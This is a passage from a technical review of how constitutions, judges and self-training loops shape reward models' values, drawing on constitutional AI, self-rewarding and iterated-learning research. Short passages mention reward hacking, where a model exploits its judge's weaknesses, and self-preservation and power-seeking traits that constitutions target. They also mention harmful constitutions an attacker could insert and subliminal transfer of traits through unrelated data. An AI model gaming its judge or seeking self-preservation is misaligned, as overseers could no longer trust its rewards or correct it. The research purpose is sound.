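Young also warns that some constitutions make a model worse. If the training text includes writing that approves of cruelty or deception, a constitution may select a direction that points away from safety. In the example above, selecting (−0.8, 0.6) leaves the trained model with a safety component of −0.40. The theorem follows from the sign of the improvement formula, but Young assumes without proof that some wording would select such a direction. An attacker would need access to the training process to use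 a harmful constitution, so accidents seem more likely than attacks. A principle in favour of "authenticity" or against being "preachy" might select a bad direction without anyone noticing. Young recommends testing constitutions by their effect on behaviour instead of just reading them.

A direction can only represent more or less of something. This suits harm better than formality or detail, where the best amount is in the middle, and Young acknowledges that the theory fails for such values. The theory also treats true safety as one direction, although people disagree about it. More seriously, it doesn't explain how a constitution's words select a direction. It predicts what happens once v_c is known, but people writing a constitution need to predict v_c itself.

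### Testing the hypothesis

Young ran no new experiments and relied on earlier results that fit the hypothesis. In 13 chat models, one direction controlled whether the model refused a request, and researchers found the same direction in base models. This supports the idea that pretraining creates it, though refusing a request isn't the same as recognising harm. In another study, replacing a large labeling model with a smaller one cut alignment quality by 4%, and a still smaller one cut it by another 11%. The larger models could have done better because they encode values better or because they understand instructions better in general.

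A stronger test would be to predict results in advance. Researchers could estimate v_c for a dozen constitutions from the network's activations, estimate v\* from human labels on separate answers, and rank the constitutions by ⟨Σv_c, v\*⟩ before training a model on each. If the ranking didn't predict which models became safer, the linear account would be wrong. To test the role of pretraining, they could pretrain two models on the same data, except with moral discussion removed for one, and apply the same constitution to both. They could also test the limit on quality by adding labels, which should stop helping at a level that depends on the labeling model.

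Canavan and colleagues' test with political statements suggests that v_c can miss its target. But they mostly measured a model's activations rather than its answers, so their work tests Young's account only indirectly.

### Changing the text

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared detailed principles with a vague one. They wrote four principles for each of five traits they didn't want an assistant to express, such as a desire for power or self-preservation. They also wrote nine versions of the idea that an AI should do what is best for humanity. They trained two of their reward models on the same questions and answers, with labels from the same 175-billion-parameter feedback model, so only the principles behind the labels differed.

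On nine tests of the unwanted traits and closely related ones, the general principles did almost as well as the specific ones for some traits. They did worst on a model's claims to have its own identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. The general principles did better on ordinary harmlessness, which neither set targeted. Detailed wording therefore gave more control over the cases its writers had in mind but covered fewer of the cases they hadn't anticipated.

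The general principles worked well on the traits only when the reward model had 175 billion parameters. The same large feedback model produced the labels for reward models of every size, and the smaller ones failed to learn the pattern in those labels. The result therefore doesn't show that small models can't interpret a vague principle. Performance with the specific principles also jumped between 52 and 175 billion parameters.

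The team then trained assistants against reward models based on the general principles. An assistant whose reward model had also learned from human helpfulness labels was nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained with the original constitution. An assistant whose reward model lacked those labels grew evasive after about 250 training steps. Both assistants declined to take positions on almost everything, including whether to welcome immigrants. None of the nine principles mentions political neutrality, so it must have come from somewhere else, probably the feedback model or the answers it chose between. Kundu and colleagues call this reliance on the model's own interpretation a "potentially huge problem". They expect the interpretation to be culture-bound and presume that the pretraining data determine it.

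In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) took the principles from the public, inviting 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and each proposal's score was the product of the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. A rule with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would just miss the cut-off at 0.72, and one with 98% and 50% would score only 0.49. The researchers also removed some proposals, merged similar ones and reworded the rest as instructions for choosing between answers.

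About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. It put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what the model should do instead of what it should avoid. The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seed.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
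|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The clearest difference was on a test of social stereotypes, where the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. Its advantage was relatively large for disability, which fits the emphasis on accessibility. The public model also explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

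These differences are small for two documents that share only half their ideas. The team trained each model once, so it isn't clear how much two runs with the same constitution would have differed. Both models also learned from the same human helpfulness labels and the same harmful prompts, and Huang, Liao and colleagues think prompts suited to the public's concerns might have been better. A principle about accessibility can't affect many labels if few answer pairs differ in accessibility.

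Principles also vary in how well they match human preferences. *C3AI* (2025) found that principles about ethics and rights were better for picking the answers people preferred than principles about neutrality and caution, but Anthropic's constitution contained many of the weaker ones.

### Changing the judge

In much of the work on AI feedback, the judge is a stronger model than the model being trained. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the benefit comes from this difference in strength. In the usual method, a student model first imitates answers written by GPT-3.5 and then learns from GPT-4's preferences. For most of the base models they tried, the second step raised the student's win rate against an older model by more than 10 percentage points.

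Students that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better, without any preference training. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the pairs, the preference step added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore came from using a stronger model for the preference step than for the demonstrations.

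This complicates Young's puzzle about improvement without new information, because GPT-4 adds a great deal of new information when it judges the answers of a seven-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues' feedback models came from the same series as the models they trained, so their result is a better example of what Young wants to explain. Sharma and colleagues also measured general instruction-following, where imitation may help more than it does with harmlessness. They used the same model to judge answers during training and to evaluate the results, so a high score means agreement with that particular model.

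The starting model mattered more than whose answers the judge compared. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on GPT-4's preferences between answers written by either model:

| Model in training | Pairs written by Llama | Pairs written by Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the model being trained shifted the win rate by 23.5 points, and changing the source of the pairs shifted it by 2.6. Win rates measure how well each model learned from the judge, not which values it adopted.

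### One principle, several readings

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) varied both the principles and the judge, but only labeled pairs and trained no reward models. Language models proposed principles that might explain human choices in three preference datasets. Six models then applied the same principles to the same pairs, marking which answer each principle favored or whether the principle didn't apply.

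When two models agreed that a principle applied, they favoured the same answer 72% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. However, one model applying the same principle twice agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models was random variation. Using a different model added about eight percentage points of disagreement. The researchers also rewrote weak principles using examples of each principle's successes and failures, but agreement between models rose only to 73%, an increase within the margin of error.

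A list of principles also leaves open how to combine them. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model's verdict based on the whole list with a simple majority vote over the separate principles. The two methods chose the same answer 73% of the time with the original principles and 78% with the rewritten ones. With the original principles, the language model's verdicts matched the human choices slightly more often than the vote did (64.5% against 60.7%), perhaps because the model could fill gaps in the list from its own preferences. Some of the accuracy credited to a constitution may therefore come from the model that applies it. Bai and colleagues' random draw is a third way of combining principles, and it could produce yet another ranking.

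*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. The researchers asked GPT-4 to run a lift under these laws during a deadly epidemic. It locked in a couple who wanted to go to the lobby, to protect them from infection. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out because keeping them locked in might do more harm. Both decisions are defensible readings of the first law.

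Courts deal with such ambiguity through precedent, appeals and agreed methods of interpretation, and constitutional AI has no close equivalent. The researchers tried two substitutes on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, using a panel of models as judges. In one, they revised rules that the judges read differently, and in the other, they told the judges which method of interpretation to use. Both made the judges agree more often. The revisions may have worked better than Clifford and colleagues' because they were meant to reduce disagreement between judges, while Clifford and colleagues selected and rewrote principles mainly to match human choices.

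### Constitutions in current training

Anthropic still uses the method in an expanded form. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. In an earlier variant for training character traits, Claude wrote user messages related to a trait, produced several answers to each, and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic then trained a preference model on the rankings. Claude models produced all of this data, so people steered the process mainly through the description of the trait.

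Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's mainline, general-access models, but some specialised models don't fully fit it. Each new Claude model that ranks responses also interprets the document anew. If successive versions differ even half as much as the models Clifford and colleagues compared, the labels could change while the text stays the same.

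## What does the self-training loop add on its own?

Seed labels, a constitution and a pretrained network all shape a reward model's judgments before it has labeled anything. During self-training, the model learns from its own labels, which contain no new information about what people prefer. Training on these labels still changes the model's confidence and can change how it judges other pairs.

### The effect on a single pair

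Let z = r(a) − r(b) be the reward gap of a pair. If z is positive, the pseudo-label marks a as the better answer, and training lowers the loss −log σ(z). Let g be the list of numbers showing how much z changes when each weight increases slightly. A small training step of size η then changes the gap by approximately

η (1 − σ(z)) ‖g‖²

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in g. None of the three factors can be negative, so the gap widens or stays the same. If z is negative, the pseudo-label marks b as better, and the same argument shows that z moves further below zero. Training on a pair's own pseudo-label therefore never reverses the verdict.

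Other pairs can reverse it. Training on a second pair, with confidence c′ and its own list g′, changes the first pair's gap by about

± η (1 − c′) ⟨g, g′⟩

where the sign is positive if the second pair's pseudo-label favours its answer a and negative if it favours b. The inner product ⟨g, g′⟩ is large when the two gaps depend on the weights in similar ways. A verdict changes only if this carry-over from other pairs works against it and outweighs the push from its own label. Pairs below the confidence threshold have no push of their own, so they are the easiest to reverse.

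The argument changes slightly if developers restart from the original language model in every round, as He and colleagues did. The new model has no gap to widen, but it is still trained on the old labels, and it will usually disagree with one only if training on the other labels has a stronger opposite effect.

### Rewarding certainty directly

Grandvalet and Bengio proposed a closely related method, entropy minimisation, in 2004. It adds the entropy of the model's predictions on unlabeled examples to the loss, so training favours confident predictions without assigning any labels. For a preference pair with p = σ(z), it pushes the gap in proportion to z·p(1 − p). This has the same sign as z, so entropy minimisation also widens gaps without reversing them. The two methods differ in which pairs they push hardest:

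| Gap | Confidence | Push from a pseudo-label | Push from entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5.0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Entropy minimisation has little effect on near ties, but pseudo-labelling affects them more than other examples unless a threshold removes them. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the two methods as equivalent in certain settings, if the pseudo-labels change at every training step.

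The widening happens because the self-training loop rounds the model's probability to a hard label, treating "probably better" as "better". If the loop kept that probability as a graded label, of the kind used in constitutional AI, training on the pair would not change the model.

### Length against honesty

A small invented example shows how carry-over can change a model's priorities. Suppose that a reward model scores answers on two features, length and honesty, and that its seed labels have given length a weight of 1.0 and honesty a weight of 0.7. An answer's score is each feature multiplied by its weight, added together. The pool contains four pairs:

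| Pair | Answer a compared with b | Length difference | Honesty difference | Gap at start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | much longer, equally honest | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.79 | 3.72 |
| 2 | longer and more honest | 1 | 1 | 1.70 | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| 3 | much longer, less honest | 2 | −1 | 1.30 | 1.93 | 2.89 |
| 4 | shorter, much more honest | −1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.21 |

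To keep the arithmetic simple, each round is one training step of size 1 on the pseudo-labels alone. A confidence threshold of 0.8 keeps pairs with a gap of at least 1.39, so the first round trains on pairs 1 and 2. Each pair's push is 1 minus its confidence, which gives 0.119 for pair 1 and 0.154 for pair 2. The weight on length rises by 0.119 × 2 + 0.154 × 1 = 0.39, to 1.39. The weight on honesty rises by 0.154, to 0.85, because the winner of pair 2 is also the more honest answer.

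The third pair's gap is now 1.93, so it enters the second round with a label that favours the longer, less honest answer. Its push of 0.127 is the largest of the three. The weight on length rises to 1.86, and the weight on honesty falls slightly to 0.82. The new weights reverse the ranking of the fourth pair, where the honest answer scored slightly higher at the start. The fourth pair was never in the training set, so the reversal is due to carry-over alone.

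The starting weights don't fully determine the result. If we swap them, so that honesty starts at 1.0 and length at 0.7, the fourth pair starts with a gap of 1.3 in favour of the honest answer. The loop still reverses this preference, after five rounds instead of two, because the pairs that pass the threshold differ more in length than in honesty. But with a threshold of 0.75, the fourth pair would have entered the first round, and its gap would have grown to 2.1. The threshold is meant to keep out errors, but it can also affect whether the model ends up favouring honesty or length.

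### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) measured what happens when a network's early labels are often wrong. Confirmation bias is their term for a network's tendency to fit its own incorrect pseudo-labels, which makes the network more certain of them and harder to correct.

Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They kept the labels of 500 or 4,000 training images and hid the rest. A 13-layer network trained on only the labeled images for the first ten of 400 passes, then on all the images, with new pseudo-labels after each pass. Each pseudo-label was a set of class probabilities rather than a single class, but an entropy term in the loss pushed these probabilities towards certainty. Another term discouraged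 the network from putting every image in the same class.

This basic method had an error of 11.40% on held-out images with 4,000 labels and 52.44% with 500. Networks trained without pseudo-labels had test errors of about 19% and 44%, respectively, so self-training seems to have helped with 4,000 labels and hurt with 500. The comparison is approximate because the networks without pseudo-labels also used extra techniques to prevent overfitting.

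Arazo and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, mixup, blends two random images and their labels in the same proportion, which discourages extreme confidence. The second puts at least 16 human-labeled images in every batch of 100. With 500 labels, an ordinary batch contains only about one.

| Method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pseudo-labeling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
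| At least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

Both remedies also made the network less certain of its wrong predictions. However, combining them worked less reliably with other architectures. With 500 labels, one network had an error of 29.50%, which fell only when training also included varying the images' colours and randomly switching off parts of the network.

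Mixup has no obvious equivalent for written answers, but developers can easily repeat the seed labels more often. In He and colleagues' final round for Llama, about one in eight pairs still had a human label, which is close to the share that worked for Arazo and colleagues. That share may have helped limit confirmation bias, but nobody has varied it to check.

The timing of errors also matters. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) ran a popular self-training method on artificial data, two interlocking crescents of points. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but much less accurate with two. They then used clustering to supply better pseudo-labels for five passes at different stages of training, which helped most at the very start. If the same applies to reward models, the first round's features and seed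 labels will have a lasting effect, because later rounds reinforce whatever they produce.

### When a student corrects its teacher

Self-training can also remove errors. Wei and colleagues proved that a new classifier trained on another classifier's pseudo-labels can be more accurate than its teacher, without any additional correct labels. The proof requires the student to be consistent, meaning it gives the same label to an example and to slightly modified versions of it, such as a photograph with a small shift or a change in colour.

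Two examples are neighbours if some of their modified versions overlap. Wei and colleagues assume expansion, which means that any small group of examples in a class has a neighbourhood several times as large as itself. If the teacher mislabels a small group of cat photographs, it will label many of their neighbours correctly. A consistent student has to give the whole neighbourhood the same label. Since the correct labels there outnumber the mistakes, the student fits the pseudo-labels better by correcting the mistakes than by copying them.

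The theorem requires the teacher to mislabel less than a third of each class, and the expansion factor to be above 3. The student's error is then at most

2/(c − 1) × the teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the teacher's error rate in its worst class, and μ is the share of examples for which some modified version has a different correct label. If the teacher is wrong 15% of the time in every class, the expansion factor is 6, and μ is 0, then the student is wrong at most 6% of the time. If μ is 1% instead, the limit rises to 8.4%.

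Preference data probably don't meet these conditions. Changing one digit or adding "not" can make the better answer the worse one, so pairs with opposite correct labels may be very close together and μ may be large. Paraphrases are safer modifications, but they don't preserve qualities such as tone. The usual self-training loop for reward models also has no consistency requirement. The cropped clips in *SURF* are the closest equivalent.

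Expansion also fails if a model's errors form a separate region with few correct neighbours. A model that prefers the longer answer to every difficult chat question may have no correct verdicts nearby to spread. This would fit the results for the Gemma model whose scores on such questions barely moved over three rounds. Wei and colleagues support the expansion assumption mainly with photographs, using an image generator to show that misclassified pictures have correctly classified neighbours. Their proof also assumes that every example has one correct label, which many preference pairs lack.

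These conditions are sufficient for improvement but not necessary. Three of the four Llama seed models that Huang and colleagues trained were wrong on more than a third of pairs, and self-training still raised their accuracy by 10 to 12 points. Something like the correction in the theorem may occur under weaker conditions, but it is not guaranteed.

### Learners who teach their successors

In the loops described so far, the unlabeled answers stay the same from round to round. In other loops the model also writes the answers, so each round changes the data for the next. Researchers who study the evolution of language have a theory of such chains called iterated learning, in which each learner forms a hypothesis from its predecessor's examples and then produces examples for its successor.

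*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains of learners who follow Bayes' rule. Before seeing any examples, each learner has the same prior, which assigns a probability P(h) to every hypothesis h. After seeing examples d, it assigns each hypothesis a posterior probability P(h|d), proportional to P(h) times the probability of d under h.

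Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner picks a hypothesis at random according to these posterior probabilities, the chain converges on the prior. If one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior, its examples have probability P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h), summed over all hypotheses. The next learner picks h with probability P(d|h)P(h)/P(d). Averaging over all possible examples cancels P(d) and leaves P(h), so the next learner's hypothesis follows the prior too. Unless some hypotheses are impossible to leave, the chain reaches this state from any starting point. The first learner's examples affect the next few learners, but every learner applies the prior.

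The result changes if each learner picks the most probable hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish give an example with two languages that use the same labels for half of all objects. Speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and the prior gives the first language a probability of 0.6. Each learner sees one object and its label. Learners who sample end up with the first language 60% of the time, while those who pick the more probable language end up with it about 95% of the time.

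The difference comes from ambiguous examples. When both languages use the same label, the example favours neither, so the language with the higher prior is likelier. A sampler picks that language 60% of the time, and a maximiser always does. A maximiser whose predecessor spoke the second language therefore has a 52.5% chance of switching to the first, while the opposite switch has a 2.5% chance. A prior of 0.51 or 0.90 would give the same 95%. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that weak learning biases can produce nearly universal features of language. By the same reasoning, a reward model's strong preference after many rounds doesn't show that the preference was strong at the start.

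A self-training reward model resembles a maximiser more than a sampler, because it labels each pair with the likelier verdict. Griffiths and Kalish mention that some ordinary neural network training methods can also be interpreted as choosing the most probable hypothesis. But two of their assumptions often fail for self-training loops. The first is that each learner sees only its predecessor's examples. Most self-training loops keep the seed labels in every round, so the human evidence doesn't fade the way the first learner's examples do. The second is that every learner starts with the same prior. This holds for the loop in He et al., but a loop that continues from the latest weights changes the prior each round.

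### Language models in the chain

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They argue that, among the hypotheses a filter allows, a chain of models settles on the one with the highest prior probability, or at least on a local peak. The filter, which removes unsuitable examples, could be a human reviewer, a test or another model. This prediction is stronger than the result in the two-language example, where about one learner in 20 still chooses the less likely language.

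In their first test, models had to work out which objects switch on a light. One copy of a model inferred a rule from a few examples and wrote new examples, and the next copy saw only the new ones. With five objects there were 243 possible rules, and the models' uncertainty about them fell almost to zero over the generations. The researchers then named one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment, which was irrelevant to the rule but made the phrase "screen: off" more familiar. When the examples gave only weak evidence, the probability of "screen: off" rose close to 1 at five of the six bias strengths they tried.

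Without a filter, the final rules also failed to explain many of the original examples. With an older version of GPT-3.5, they explained an average of 4.8 of the eight. When an external program checked each proposed rule against those examples, the average rose to 7.7. Asking the model to check its own rules against them gave 7.0. Both checks use the original examples again in every generation, much as repeating seed labels does.

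Ren and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B over several rounds with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. Llama wrote the answers, and another language model chose the more helpful ones. Llama's answers grew much longer than those of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. When they told the judge to prefer concise answers, this growth slowed and the answers remained helpful, but an overly strict instruction made them less helpful. The test shows that a loop can amplify a preference for length, but it doesn't show whether the preference came from Llama's prior or from the judge. Since changing the judge's instruction slowed the growth, the results suggest that the judge contributed a good deal.

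It is less clear whether language models learn as the theory assumes. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models the results of biased coin flips in a prompt. The models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and their errors came mostly from poor priors. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether models sample their answers or choose them deterministically. Psychologists use iterated learning to measure people's priors, which works only if the learners sample. If a language model always gives its most likely answer, iterated learning may exaggerate the model's prior instead of revealing it.

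These studies provide the examples in a prompt and don't retrain the model. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the comparison to models fine-tuned on their own text, with 50,000 passages handed from each generation to the next. According to the paper, passing on so many examples slows the amplification of biases but doesn't stop it. A reward model's pseudo-labels also differ from text because each passes on only a choice between two answers. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that methods in which a model evaluates answers don't fit their theory directly, unless the evaluations count as part of the data.

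### Models that judge their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write answers and to judge them. Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt, then scored them when prompted to act as a judge. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, trained the model on these preference pairs with DPO, and used the trained model to start the next round. Over three rounds, the model got better at both following instructions and judging answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers, it scored higher than several leading models of the time, including a 2023 version of GPT-4.

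*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version, in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Putting r = log π₀ into the earlier formula for the ideal trained model makes each answer's new probability proportional to π₀^(1 + 1/τ). With τ = 1, three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 move to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after one round, and the first reaches 0.94 after two. The order of the answers never changes. This is the widening effect again, applied to whole answers.

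Yuan and colleagues' model could do more than this, because when prompted to judge answers, it may rank them differently from how likely it is to write them. The loop can then bring the model's writing closer to its judging, as in Young's explanation of constitutional AI. The quality of the judge limits the improvement. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a successor called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own judgments. Its developers argued that a judge that doesn't improve leads to reward hacking, where the writer learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They also had to counteract the judge's preference for long answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the earlier methods do poorly on mathematics.

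*CREAM* (2024) addresses unreliable labels by relying less on a model's preferences when successive versions of the model rank the answers differently. In its tests with Llama 3, the results depended heavily on how the model judged its own answers. Before self-rewarding, the model averaged 80.2 across four tests of commonsense or science questions and one of school mathematics. After two rounds, the average was 77.2 with a judging prompt, 80.7 with rewards based on the model's own probabilities, and 83.4 with *CREAM*'s correction. The judging prompt lowered scores on four of the tests but slightly raised the mathematics score. All five tests have correct answers, so the results show that poor self-labels can damage a model's knowledge, but the tests don't measure the effect on its values.

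### A reward model that trains alongside the writer

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, kept the reward model separate but trained it on fresh answers from the language model it was improving. Their method, SAVE, started from a three-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that had already learned from preference labels. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers and the reward model scores them. A second output of the reward model, the anchor, predicts the average score for that prompt. The method treats answers that score above the anchor as good and those that score below it as bad, and drops any that score too close to it. Training then pushes the scores of good answers further above the anchor and those of bad answers further below it.

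Self-training raised the average score on six reward benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3 when a four-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the answers. More training on existing preference data gave 76.4. When an older, smaller Qwen model wrote the answers, the average reached 76.7, but the score on the benchmark of human preferences fell from 68.4 to 67.5. The average gains are small, and Wang and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the results.

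Two simpler versions are more informative about the loop. One trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group and brought almost no improvement. Wang and colleagues explain that the two answers may be equally good, but training still widens the gap between their scores, which teaches the reward model to value superficial differences. The other version replaced the predicted average with the group's actual average, and the benchmark score fell to about 69.

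This second change looks minor, and Wang and colleagues say little about why it did so much damage. One likely reason is that some answers in a group will always be above the group's actual average and others below it, even if all of them are good. Many of the resulting labels will then reflect no real difference in quality. With a predicted average, a whole group can fall above or below it, and SAVE then discards the group.

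### Traits in unrelated data

Removing sensitive topics from the pool may not prevent a loop from passing on a model's leanings. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes one version of their experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, ask it to continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the teacher and student came from the same starting network.

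A simple calculation suggests why a shared starting network matters for carry-over. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small change δ. On any input, its output then differs from the starting model's by about ⟨g, δ⟩, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to copy this output moves its weights by a positive multiple of ⟨g, δ⟩g. The component of this movement along δ is proportional to ⟨g, δ⟩², which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, learning to copy the same output needn't move its weights in the same direction. In the cat experiment, a prompt supplied the trait, so this calculation is only a rough guide to what happened there.

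A self-training reward model starts from the same network as its teacher, which is an earlier version of itself. In principle, the teacher's pseudo-labels on cooking or programming could therefore help preserve the model's political leanings. This is less of a concern than the cat experiment suggests, because nobody has deliberately given the teacher a new trait, and a choice between two answers carries much less information than a sequence of numbers. According to the 2026 paper, the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the effect may not occur when developers retrain the whole network.

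### Can the loop create a preference?

Most of these results are examples of amplification or selection. Training widens existing gaps, a threshold selects which verdicts training reinforces, and a chain of learners drifts towards what its members already found likely. But the length and honesty example shows the loop can also produce a preference that the starting model didn't have.

If the model instead starts with a weight of 1.5 on length and zero on honesty, the same four pairs all pass the threshold, and the pseudo-labels favour the longer answer in each. Two of the longer answers are less honest than the shorter ones they are paired with, and one is more honest. After one round, the weight on honesty is −0.23, so the model prefers the less honest of two equally long answers, although neither its starting weights nor any person favoured dishonesty.

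This new preference comes from a correlation in the pool, where longer answers tend to be less honest. The loop also needs an existing preference to reinforce, because if both weights start at zero, every gap is zero. If the model starts out preferring shorter answers to the same degree, the weight on honesty becomes +0.23. The loop can therefore create a preference by association, but the direction depends on what the model already favoured and on which answers the developers put in the pool.

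## Does agreement among a model's own judgments make them right?

Knowing what caused a reward model's ranking does not settle whether anyone should rely on it. A child may believe that stealing is wrong only because a parent said so, and the belief can still be correct. But learning the cause of a judgment can weaken the case for trusting it. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma ranked "freedom" and "love" differently after training on the same labels, so a developer who relies on one of them needs some reason to think it started from the better model. Self-training seems to supply a reason, because the model's judgments tend to agree with one another after several rounds. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much evidence such agreement provides that the judgments are right.

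### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed that people can justify their moral views by adjusting their judgments and principles until the two agree. This is called reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with considered judgments, which are those they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer, and looks for general principles that explain them. Someone may hold the principle that lying is always wrong but also judge that it is right to lie to a murderer about where a victim is hiding. They then have to revise either the principle or the judgment.

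In the narrow version of the method, the person considers only principles that roughly match the judgments they already hold. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and may end up with very different views. Norman Daniels described wide equilibrium in 1979 as a fit among three sets of beliefs, which Weissbord's *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* lists as considered judgments, moral principles and relevant background theories, such as a theory of what a person is. Daniels added an independence constraint, which requires the background theories to rest partly on something other than the judgments that the principles already explain. Otherwise the theories add no new support for the principles.

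Self-training follows a similar sequence:

| Step | Reflective equilibrium | Self-training loop |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Considered judgments | Seed labels and pretrained features |
| Filter | Rawls lets people discard judgments they hold with little confidence | Developers discard pairs below the confidence threshold |
| Generalise | Find principles that explain the judgments | Fit the weights to the labels |
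| Revise | Change a principle or a judgment, whichever is less convincing | Relabel the pool with the new weights |
| Consult other material | Rival principles, arguments and background theories | None, unless developers add some |
| Stop | The person no longer wants to revise anything | The labels settle or the planned rounds run out |

Qiu and colleagues also compare their coherence optimisation to reflective equilibrium, and suggest that work on reflective equilibrium describes the states in which the optimisation could end. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) accepts the analogy but denies that optimisation is reflective equilibrium, because an optimiser's formal objective is fixed, while a reflecting person revises the principles themselves.

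The table supports that caution. A person who notices that two judgments clash can ask which has the better reasons, but in the training loop the result depends on how strongly each example pushes the weights. The seed labels usually stay fixed even if they are mistaken. Because the loop includes no rival principles, it can reach at best a narrow reflective equilibrium. Anthropic's researchers came closer to the wide kind outside the training run, when they disliked their assistant's preachy replies and rewrote the constitution.

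Philosophers disagree even about whether to filter out uncertain judgments. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues against discarding them in advance because many of them together could outweigh one firm conviction. The arithmetic supports this if the judgments are independent. Six agreeing judgments that are each 60% likely to be right have combined odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, which beats the 9 to 1 odds of a single opposing judgment at 90%. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would keep only the single judgment. In the encyclopedia's example, a person with far-right commitments feels some hesitant sympathy for equality. Discarding that sympathy would remove a judgment that reflection might have strengthened.

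### Coherent fictions

Richard Brandt criticized reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wrote that a person's firm moral conviction gives a belief "a status no better than fiction", and that making several fictions consistent doesn't turn them into facts. He thought that people's moral convictions come largely from the tradition they grew up in, so the method might only reshuffle that tradition's prejudices.

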